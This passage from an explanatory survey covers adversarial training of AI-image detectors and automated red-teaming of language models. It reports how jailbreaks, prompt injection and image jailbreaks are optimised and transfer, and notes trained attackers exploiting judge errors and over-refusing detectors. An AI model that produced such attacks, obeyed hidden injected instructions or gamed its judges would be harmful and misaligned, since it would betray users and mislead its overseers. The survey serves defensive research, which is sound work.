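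The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and on fake ones. Random guessing scores 50%. Averaged over seven benchmarks, balanced accuracy rose 14.6 points for a ResNet-50 detector, from 63.5% to 78.1%, and 6.5 points for a stronger detector built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, from 87.4% to 93.9%. Two further rounds, each with an attacker trained against the latest detector, added only 1.3 and 0.7 points for ResNet-50.

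Some of the gain comes simply from having more generated pictures. The next table compares additions to the ResNet-50 detector's training data, using five of the benchmarks.

| Added training pictures | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures | 67.5% |
| Per-image attacks on pixels | 70.6% |
| Per-image attacks on latents | 70.2% |
| PROBE | 76.0% |

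Using ordinary pictures gives about a third of PROBE's improvement, and using per-image attacks gives little more than half. A plausible reason for the gap is that a trained attacker has to find changes that work across many prompts, and these changes are more likely to resemble what other generators do.

Retraining on the generator's images improves the detector even without the perceptual penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the images' average HPSv3 score fell from 4.37 to 0.01, but the retrained detector still reached 74.7% accuracy, 11.2 points above where it started. The degraded images are still AI-generated, so their training labels are correct.

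These gains may be slightly overstated. Cao and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ because accuracy on the seven test benchmarks peaked there, with neighbouring values one or two points lower. They also used accuracy "on all datasets" to decide when to stop retraining. If those datasets include the benchmarks, the test images also influenced the choice of the final detector.

Retraining with PROBE also fails to help on some generators. On pictures from BigGAN, an older GAN, the ResNet-50 detector scored 50.0% before retraining and 49.4% afterwards. Cao and colleagues found that BigGAN's pictures lie far from PROBE's in the detector's feature space and have a grid-like frequency pattern that PROBE's lack. In one benchmark, retraining brought no gain on DALL·E 2 or Adobe Firefly either. The DINOv2 detector improved on BigGAN from 80.2% to 95.0%, so a detector with richer pretrained features can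 partly make up for patterns missing from PROBE's pictures.

### SPARED

*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that edits real photographs instead of generating new images. The attacker is a LoRA correction to an image editor, which receives a photograph and an instruction such as "remove the cup". The detector is a multimodal language model with nine billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering "real" or "fake". It is trained with GRPO and rewarded only for a correct answer. The detector sees both the photograph and its edited version, so it cannot succeed by learning which collection an image came from.

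Using an editor brings back the label problem. If the editor hardly changes the photograph, "fake" is technically the right label, but there is almost nothing for a detector to find. An attacker rewarded only for fooling the detector can therefore do well by barely editing. Bao and colleagues prevent this with a gate. A separate network scores from 0 to 1 how faithfully the edit follows its instruction, and the attacker's reward is

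$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if faithfulness} \ge 0.7 \text{ and the detector errs on the pair} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A weighted sum would give partial credit for meeting only one of the two conditions. The table compares the gate with a sum that adds 1 point to the faithfulness score if the image fools the detector.

| Edit | Faithfulness | Detector errs | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
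|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph almost unchanged | 0.1 | Yes | 1.1 | 0 |
| Cup removed, edit detected | 0.9 | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cup removed, edit undetected | 0.8 | Yes | 1.8 | 1 |

Both rewards rank the last edit highest, but early in training the attacker may not produce any edits like it. The weighted sum would then push the attacker towards leaving photographs alone, because 1.1 is higher than 0.9. A larger weight on faithfulness would reverse that order, but the right weight might change as the detector improved. The gated reward scores the other two edits 0. But if no edit in a group meets both conditions, they all score 0 and the attacker has nothing to learn from.

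Rewarding the attacker whenever the detector "errs on the pair" creates another weakness, because the attacker is also rewarded when the detector calls the untouched photograph fake. Bao and colleagues included this case to target errors on real photographs. But every faithful edit of such a photograph scores 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish edits that are hard to detect from those that are easy to detect.

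Supervised training on example explanations first brought the detector to 69.6% accuracy on DeepfakeJudge-Detect, a benchmark of real, generated and edited images. Accuracy then rose to 72.1%, 76.0% and 79.5% over three rounds. The first round used edits from the original editor, before any attacker training, so only the last 7.4 points of the gain involved a trained attacker. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from edited photographs, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 82.5%. The untrained model was already 95.3% accurate on fully generated images.

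Bao and colleagues checked whether other kinds of extra training would have worked as well. Every row in the next table starts from the detector after the first round. SPARED used no training data from AnomReason-Deepfake, a second benchmark.

| Further training | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | AnomReason-Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| Longer training on the same edits | 74.3% | 88.0% |
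| New photographs, untrained editor | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| One round with a trained attacker | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| The same round without the gate | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Two rounds with trained attackers | 79.5% | 92.2% |

After one round, the trained attacker has only a small advantage. On AnomReason-Deepfake, longer training on the old edits did slightly better, though it used 4.7 times the training budget. The second round is stronger evidence for the trained attacker, because neither alternative came close to its results.

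Removing the gate left the detector worse than before the round. The attacker's typical edit became 27% smaller, and the detector learned to classify realistic photographs as fake. It caught 95.1% of the fakes but correctly identified only 38.2% of the real photographs.

The full method also lost accuracy on one generator family in the last round. On images from ten families that SPARED had not trained on, average accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.8%, but accuracy on Janus fell from 86.5% to 73.1%. An average can hide a serious loss like this, which matters to a defender because an attacker can choose which generator to use. Bao and colleagues blame the all-or-nothing reward, which doesn't control how difficult the training images are for each family. They suggest a graded reward but have not tested one. Adding training data from the benchmark's own collection and another dataset raised accuracy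 on Janus to 84.3%.

### A penalty, a gate or two stages

PROBE, SPARED and APA all have to stop the attacker from getting reward by ruining the image or, in SPARED's case, by avoiding the edit.

| | PROBE | SPARED | APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack must preserve | The picture the original generator would have drawn | The requested edit | The original photograph |
| Method | A weighted penalty | A minimum score | A generator fitted to the photograph, then a limit on the latent |
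| Effect of a slightly worse picture | A slightly higher loss | None above the minimum, total loss of reward below it | None during the attack stage |

The choice depends partly on how each attacker learns. PROBE and APA follow the gradient of their rewards, and an all-or-nothing gate has no useful gradient. SPARED's reinforcement learning method needs only a score for each finished edit, so it can use a gate. A developer could still discard any of APA's finished pictures that fail the gate, but this would not guide APA's search.

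The effect of a failed constraint on the label also matters. In PROBE, a badly drawn picture is still fake, and removing the penalty lost 3.4 of the 14.6 points. Removing SPARED's gate turned a gain of 3.9 points into a loss of 5.4, because the detector was learning to label almost-real images as fake. In APA, a ruined picture may no longer match its label at all, so APA needs a strict constraint.

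A gate depends on its scoring network. SPARED's scorer judges whether the edit follows the instruction, so an edit could pass and still look odd, or pass by exploiting an error in the scorer. PROBE's perceptual features are also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The experiments show that some constraint helps both methods, but neither group tried the other's constraint on its own task. APA's comparison with its one-stage version does not show which approach is better either.

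### Attackers who adapt

The benchmark gains show that the detectors recognise more kinds of generated images, but not how well they would resist someone who studies the retrained version and attacks it again. Both methods end by training the detector, whereas a real attacker can act after the detector is in use. PROBE's extra rounds trained new attackers against improved detectors, but Cao and colleagues report only the benchmark accuracy that followed, not how often the new attackers succeeded. Bao and colleagues' main results include no attack on the final SPARED detector.

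Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with a per-image attack in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. They changed only the generator's starting noise until a detector classified the image as real, made 6,000 such images and retrained detectors on them. Their best detector averaged 94.6% accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark covering eight generators, up from 79.2% before retraining. They then repeated the attack on three versions of the detector.

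| Detector | Attack success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 75% | 44 |
| Retrained final layer | 57% | 63 |
| Retrained with LoRA | 25% | 161 |

Retraining the detector on adversarial pictures made the attack slower and less successful, though it still worked a quarter of the time. The test covered only 100 prompts and used the same kind of attack as the retraining, so a different attack might do better. The most resistant detector, which used LoRA, also had more adjustable weights than the original. Those weights may explain some of its resistance, because Zhou and colleagues did not attack a LoRA detector trained without the adversarial pictures for comparison.

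Retraining can also reduce accuracy on familiar images. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 detector this way, its average accuracy on GenImage rose by four points, but its accuracy on images from the generator used for training fell from 99.3% to 84.1%.

An equivalent test for PROBE would be to train a new attacker against the final detector, with at least the original budget, and report how many of the attacker's realistic pictures the detector missed. For SPARED, only edits that follow their instructions should count. Otherwise, a high success rate could come from photographs the attacker had barely changed.

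### Tests by other groups

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors that do well on clean images also withstand attack, though they did not include PROBE or SPARED. They optimised small pixel changes against seven detectors at once, then tested the altered images on nine others. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake image a higher "fake" score than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. DDA, one of the strongest detectors in PROBE's comparison, did better than a detector called Effort on clean images but worse under attack. With changes of up to 16/255, DDA's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.34, while Effort's fell from 0.70 to 0.56.

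All nine detectors lost accuracy, and Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that none of the current detectors they examined is reliably robust. They treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement for robustness. A detector that passes could still be vulnerable to an attack designed specifically for it.

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PROBE on a different problem, AI-generated documents such as receipts and invoices that nobody had altered to evade detection. PROBE had the highest average accuracy of nine existing detectors, but this was only 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised text-to-image documents from Seedream 4.5 almost perfectly (99.5%) but did little better than guessing on those from GPT-Image-2 (51.2%). On electronic documents that had never been printed or photographed, its accuracy was 39.1% for one model's edits and 36.1%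 for another's.

PROBE's attacker generated images from captions of everyday photographs, so it probably produced few that looked like documents. Fu and colleagues trained their own detector on photographed documents and had it examine the areas with the most text. It averaged 85.3%, but only 65.6% and 50.0% on the two sets of edited electronic documents. SPARED appeared in August 2026, and all the results given here for it come from its developers.

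## How does this relate to jailbreaking text models?

SPARED trains an image editor and a detector against each other, an approach that researchers had already used to protect language models from jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. (Fine-tuning can also remove safety training, but it changes the model's weights instead of its input.)

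In both APA and a jailbreak, an attacker searches for an input that makes a model fail. The main difference is that APA uses an image generator to fool a separate classifier, while a jailbreak targets the text generator itself, getting it to write harmful text it was trained not to write.

| | APA | Jailbreaking a text model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | The starting latent of one photograph, or the caption's embedding | The words of a prompt, or the weights of a model that writes prompts |
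| What counts as success | Any wrong label | A harmful answer that is also useful |
| What keeps the input natural | A generator fitted to the photograph, and a limit on the latent | A language model that writes the prompt, often with a KL penalty (some attacks have no such constraint) |
| Who judges | A surrogate classifier during the attack, then the photograph's original label | A safety classifier or another language model |
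| What transfers | The finished picture | Often the finished prompt, and sometimes the attacker's skill at writing new ones |

### Words and latents

A latent is continuous, so APA can follow a gradient in small steps. A prompt, however, is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary), so a gradient step may lead to a list of numbers that matches no token. Much recent work therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. Like DDPO, this approach needs only a score for each attempt.

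An attacker with full access to a model can avoid the problem by changing the numbers that represent words inside it, much as APA-GC-P does with the caption. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with a prefix of 80 adjustable vectors. The prefix could jailbreak the model it was optimised on but had almost no effect on other models, even ones whose vectors had the same length. APA-GC-P does transfer, probably because the altered embedding is used only inside the attacker's own generator, and the target classifier receives an ordinary picture.

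### A wrong label and a harmful answer

APA succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but a jailbreak has a narrower goal. A model that agrees to a dangerous request but then writes something vague or false has broken its rules without helping the attacker. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for answers that are "harmful-yet-helpful", and uses another language model to score them.

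Jailbreaks also have a counterpart to the label problem. If an attacker rewrites a harmful request until it is harmless, the model is right to answer it, just as a classifier is right to answer "cat" when an attack has changed a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. The attacker can also put the harmful content into the prompt and ask only for a translation. The output would then look like a successful jailbreak, even though the attacker already had the harmful content.

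*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) deals with the translation problem in an attacker trained at OpenAI. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. One filter rejects attacks that only ask for a superficial change to forbidden content, and another rejects prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation. The filters work like SPARED's gate, since an attack that fails either one gets no reward.

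### Fooling the judge instead of the model

A trained attacker for language models has nearly the same objective as a generator tuned for human taste. Let $\pi$ be the model that writes the attack $a$, let $M$ be the target model that gives the answer $y$, and let $J$ be the judge's score for how harmful the answer is. The attacker's training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; y\sim M(a)}\big[J(a,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

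The KL term helps keep the prompts fluent by holding them close to what an ordinary language model would write. There is a similar trade-off between fluency and fooling the target when the target is a detector of machine-written text. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell et al., 2024) used DPO to lower one detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, and found that the weakest KL penalty fooled another detector best but produced nonsense.

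In this objective, a high score can occur because the target gave a harmful answer or because the judge wrongly rated a harmless one as harmful. APA has no separate judge during its attack because its reward directly measures the surrogate's mistake.

Judging errors matter more as the target becomes safer. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 2% of harmless ones. If the target gives harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 attacks, the judge wrongly flags 14 of the other 700, and these false alarms make up about 4% of the rewards. If better training reduces the harmful answers to 10, the judge wrongly flags about 20, and two thirds of the rewards now train the attacker to fool the judge. The defender receives the same faulty scores, so it also learns to avoid harmless answers that the judge flags.

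Wallace and colleagues used some tests that automatically check whether a model has broken a rule, and their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which a harmless answer counted as a violation. Bao and colleagues describe a related pattern in earlier work on language models, where attackers rewarded only for winning drifted towards trivial or unnatural attacks.

### One model in both roles

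Red-teaming is the search for a model's failures. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write test prompts for other language models, which was much cheaper than having people write every prompt. But an attacker trained against a fixed target can keep using the same weakness, because the target never learns to resist it.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains one model to play both attacker and defender. In each round, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a plain request, disguising it if it is harmful and making it look suspicious if it is harmless. The model then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A safety classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether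 the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

The defender gains a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains or loses another reward depending on whether it was right to refuse. If both rewards are worth 1 point, the scores are:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
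| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half the original requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything averages about 1 point, while one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can average 2. The attacker gets a separate reward for keeping the original intent, which makes it harder to win by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. A KL penalty applies to every token that either role writes.

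Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe against any prompt if training reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always score at least zero by refusing. If some prompt led to an average score below zero, the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium. The proof defines safety by the judge's score, so it does not cover harmful answers that the judge misses. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

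The experiments support training both the attacker and the defender. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker trained against a fixed defender also preserved the original intent of requests less often, so some of its wins probably came from changing the request itself, much as an image edit can turn the dog into a cat.

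Self-play also produced a better defender. Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, originally gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised requests in a test set called WildJailbreak. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. Both versions also trained on examples of ordinary conversation. Self-play without those examples reduced harmful answers to 27.2%, but made the model much worse at following everyday instructions. Its win rate against a reference model fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the conversation examples, the win rate was 38.1%, though the model gave more harmful answers than it did without them.

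Liu and colleagues also checked whether the defender had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard's errors. They trained another copy of a smaller model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. This copy did better than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures, including on tests that WildGuard scored. If training mainly exploited the judge's errors, the copy trained with WildGuard should have done better on those tests.

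### Separate attacker and defender

Using the same weights for the attacker and the defender can make training unstable, because an update that helps the attacker may harm the defender. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two models and trains them in turn with GRPO. A safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from examples covering 20 ways of rewriting a request.

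Wen and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee by requiring the defender to give its best response to every possible prompt, a condition called subgame perfection. Every answer the defender might give then scores at least zero. A Nash equilibrium does not require best responses to prompts that the attacker never sends, so the defender might answer such a prompt harmfully one time in ten and still have a positive average score. The stronger guarantee still depends on the judge, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium for a large language model is generally intractable.

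The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B as the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. Qwen3Guard was the judge for the first four rows.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% |
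| HarmBench, plain requests | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench, plain requests, judged by GPT-4o | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks, ten strategies per request | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

MAGIC does best on every row, but the size of its improvement depends heavily on the judge. By Qwen3Guard's scores, MAGIC removes more than nine tenths of the harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests. By GPT-4o's scores, it removes only about half. Qwen3Guard provided MAGIC's training reward, so overfitting to that judge may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap and was trained mainly with WildGuard. GPT-4o may apply a stricter standard, or the two tests may have used different selections of requests.

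The last row is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do. These attacks take several turns of conversation, and a request counts as a success if any of ten strategies works. Training with MAGIC lowered the success rate of individual attempts from 50.7% to 43.0%, but an attacker who can try all ten strategies still succeeds on most requests.

Wen and colleagues also compared MAGIC with simpler kinds of training, using harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak.

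| Training | Harmful requests that succeed | Suspicious-looking but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker and defender in turn (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Here the simpler methods block more attacks than MAGIC, but MAGIC refuses fewer harmless requests. When trained without an attacker, the model rejects half of the harmless requests that look suspicious. SPARED's detector became similarly overcautious without its gate. MAGIC doesn't always avoid this problem. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the share of harmless requests answered on another test, XSTest, fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

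### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since used the same approach to train GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Most of the training concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an e-mail or a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. The user is then a victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

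Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they used many defenders. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks designed for one often failed on the others, which showed that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. Such attacks are useful to a defender, which benefits from a wide range of attacks, but not to APA, which tries to find one picture that fools every classifier.

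OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. To test whether the protection carried over to harder cases, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Across these and other withheld attacks and tasks, the model's resistance rose above 50%, reaching 89% in the best case. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could query the model repeatedly while refining each attack.

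These results show a large improvement on earlier models, but the attacker had not trained against GPT-5.6 itself. As with PROBE, a harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished defender. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection written by people, although the automatic judge wrongly counted one as a success. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on ordinary jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

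### Images as jailbreaks

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It typically has an image encoder that turns the picture into vectors and a language model that processes those vectors along with the user's words. Because pixel values are nearly continuous, an attacker can use gradients to optimise the image, even though the words are discrete. In 2023, Carlini et al. and Qi et al. showed that an optimised image could make such a model produce harmful text. Qi et al. also found that one image could work with many different requests.

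Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open vision-language models and found that they transferred poorly, although attacks on classifiers often transfer, as do many text jailbreaks. They optimised images to raise the probability of harmful and useful answers across a set of requests. The images always jailbroke the model they were made for, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on other models. Optimising an image against eight models at once took about as many steps and jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

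The attack transferred only between very similar models. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked one model, then tested versions that had started from the same weights and been trained on additional data. The score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Extra training on the same data also weakened the effect. After two more passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% measured without an attack. When the researchers optimised an image against eight models closely related to a target, the attack transferred almost completely to most targets, but a real attacker would rarely have that many close relatives of a commercial model.

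### Why the images might not transfer

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by where an attack acts. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. Another network can compute exactly the same function with different internal numbers:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x) \qquad\qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to $x$ affects them equally. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ in the original network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the other.

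For example, let $w$ and $\delta$ both be $(1, 0)$, and let $Q$ be a quarter turn. The attack changes the original network's output by 1 but doesn't change the other network's output. With many dimensions and a random rotation, the transferred effect is typically $1/\sqrt{H}$ of the original, where $H$ is the number of internal values, and it pushes the output in the wrong direction half the time. For $H = 4{,}096$, the transferred effect is about 1.6% of the original.

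Their experiments followed the same pattern. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on pixels transferred well between them, while attacks on internal values mostly did not. They also optimised text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tested each jailbreak on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, so some text jailbreaks transferred even between the kind of models that had resisted transferred images.

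The explanation is less clear for pictures than for internal values. Every vision-language model accepts pixels, so an adversarial picture is a change to the input. But Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, it acts more like a change to internal values, because the picture arrives as vectors that each model arranges in its own way. In support, they found that image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose vectors were arranged similarly.

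### Pictures that models misdescribe

An image can also make a vision-language model describe something that isn't there, and attacks of this kind transfer well. The closest to APA is Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI), which Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, developed. PSI starts with one photograph, such as a piano, and tries to make the model describe another, such as a horse. Its objective multiplies two probabilities:

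$$\max_{x_{adv}}\; p_F(f_{tar} \mid x_{adv})\; p_D(x_{adv})$$

The first is high when surrogate models detect features of the target image in the altered photograph, and the second is high when the result looks like a natural image. APA has the same division between a reward and a prior. PSI's prior covers natural images in general, so PSI needs another way to preserve the piano. It computes the noise that would reproduce the original photograph at each denoising step and adds that noise back during the attack.

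GPT-4o compared each model's description of the altered picture with its description of the target image, and an attack counted as successful if the similarity score was at least 0.3, a lenient threshold. The last column excludes answers that mentioned signs of tampering, such as an unnatural overlay. FOA is an earlier attack that changes pixels under a norm limit.

| Model | FOA | PSI | PSI, no signs of tampering mentioned |
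|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 78.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Grok-4 | 80.0% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6% | 21.8% | 15.2% |

PSI transfers only slightly better than FOA to most of these models, all of which now have successors. Its larger advantage is that its pictures look more natural. Even so, GPT-5's answers mentioned something odd in the picture in about a fifth of PSI's successful attacks. If a faint horse is visible over the piano, a description that includes a horse is partly correct, so the correct label is unclear in these attacks too.

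Making a model call a piano a horse isn't a jailbreak, because the wrong description breaks no safety rule. The two kinds of attack may also transfer differently between models. Image encoders trained on similar pictures and captions learn similar features for a horse, but a jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request, and there may be no visual feature that does this in every model.

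GPT-Red uses images to attack language models in a simpler way. Wallace and colleagues gave it access to an image generator, which it used to put written instructions in realistic pictures. As in APA, a generator produces a natural-looking image that makes another model fail. But GPT-Red's attack works because the target model reads the instructions, which a person could also read, so it doesn't depend on a hidden weakness in the image encoder.

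### The evidence in 2026

More recent work has found image jailbreaks that transfer between less closely related models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised images on a single open model. The images had an average success rate of about 32% against three small commercial models, on a test that left out the most harmful requests. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (October 2026) reported that images made with open models could also bypass the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

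Schaeffer and colleagues had reported only that they largely failed to find such attacks, not that the attacks were impossible. Cui and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate, the same problem that diffusion augmentation addresses in APA. If they are right, differences between models' internal values make transfer harder but don't prevent it, and a transfer test can fail because the attack is weak as well as because the models are safe.

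## What risks does the dual use create, and what reduces them?

Alignment research and attacks on classifiers use much of the same machinery, so progress in one can help the other. The argument that this dual use is dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment methods can optimise a generator for any reward.
2. Open weights let anyone supply the reward.
3. Natural-looking errors do damage wherever a classifier guards something.
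4. Better alignment tools therefore also help attackers.

### How far the argument holds

Mathematically, the same optimisation can serve alignment or attack. Lamba and colleagues describe alignment as adjusting a generator to maximise a reward function, and the process is the same whatever that function measures. Clark and colleagues showed this by rewarding a generator for making a classifier output the label "cat". This doesn't mean attackers can express everything they want as a reward, because the formula has to use a surrogate model's error in place of the hidden system's error.

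The second premise holds for the generators that most of these attacks use. APA runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights anyone can download, and ACA needs only about two minutes per picture on one graphics card. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that efficient fine-tuning has made it much cheaper to adapt open models to harmful purposes. A company that offers its generator only through a website withholds the gradients that APA needs, but users can still generate many pictures and keep the ones that fool a surrogate. Closing future models would also leave people with the copies of older ones they have already downloaded. A good surrogate may be harder to find than a generator. Many ImageNet classifiers are public, but a platform's private filter may not closely resemble any public model, and APA transfers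 less well to classifiers whose design differs from the surrogate's.

The third premise is the weakest, because it combines several conditions. The classifier's decision has to matter, and the attacker must have no easier way past it. Someone who would notice an unnatural picture also has to be watching, because otherwise the attacker gains nothing from making the picture look natural.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how much alignment research adds to what attackers already had. ACA fooled unseen classifiers about 60% of the time without using preference alignment. Much of the progress in alignment is better data about people's taste and better models of it, which are of little use to attackers. The methods attackers can use are those that pass a reward's gradient back through many denoising steps and those that keep a generator from overfitting to one reward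 model. The conclusion is therefore true of only part of alignment research, and the amount of harm depends mainly on the third premise.

### What real attackers do

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need changes too small for people to notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A thief using a fake face to unlock a stolen phone has no reason to care whether it looks natural. Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing attacks under a norm limit, and APA avoids part of this criticism by dropping the limit. But APA still has to keep its result close to one particular photograph, which few of the attackers in their examples need to do.

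Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. One of their cases is a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

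This sample could miss the more sophisticated attacks. An attack that made the classifier confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain samples. APA's reward favours confident errors because the surrogate's loss keeps rising after the label has changed. Natural-looking attacks are also hard to recognise afterwards, because in a platform's records a successful one looks like an ordinary photograph that the classifier misclassified.

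Attackers' preference for simple methods may also depend on how defenders treat failed attempts. Suppose a cropped picture takes one second to make and gets past a filter 5% of the time, while a diffusion attack takes two minutes and succeeds 75% of the time. In two minutes, an attacker could make 120 cropped pictures and expect about six to get through, compared with fewer than one from the diffusion attack. But if the platform closes an account after three rejected pictures, the chance of getting at least one of the first three through is 14% with cropping and 98% with the diffusion attack. Defenders who penalize failed attempts therefore give attackers a reason to switch from simple methods to diffusion attacks.

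Researchers have produced most of the more elaborate attacks on working systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one group of cases, academics attacked realistic or even production systems without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out these attacks in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe several similar cases from the same catalogue, including attacks on an e-mail filter and a malware detector, and note that none led to attacks in the wild.

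Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies programs that watch network traffic for break-ins, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It adds no new count of incidents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to sceptics that an attacker without gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This search would work much like a gradient attack, but less efficiently. Even if criminals do not use gradients, that is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

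Both studies deal with network traffic or software files, not images. The face-recognition and phishing cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe date from 2020 to 2022, before researchers published ACA or APA, so they can't show whether criminals have since adopted such methods.

### Four places where classifiers stand guard

**Content moderation** has the longest record of real evasion. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who crop a boxing match, or film it from a television screen, so that copyright filters miss it. Viewers accept the damage because they want to watch the match. Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass the person in it has to keep that person recognisable, but can also accept visible edits. Spammers build pictures from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. These attackers have to preserve some content, but they rarely need a natural-looking picture.

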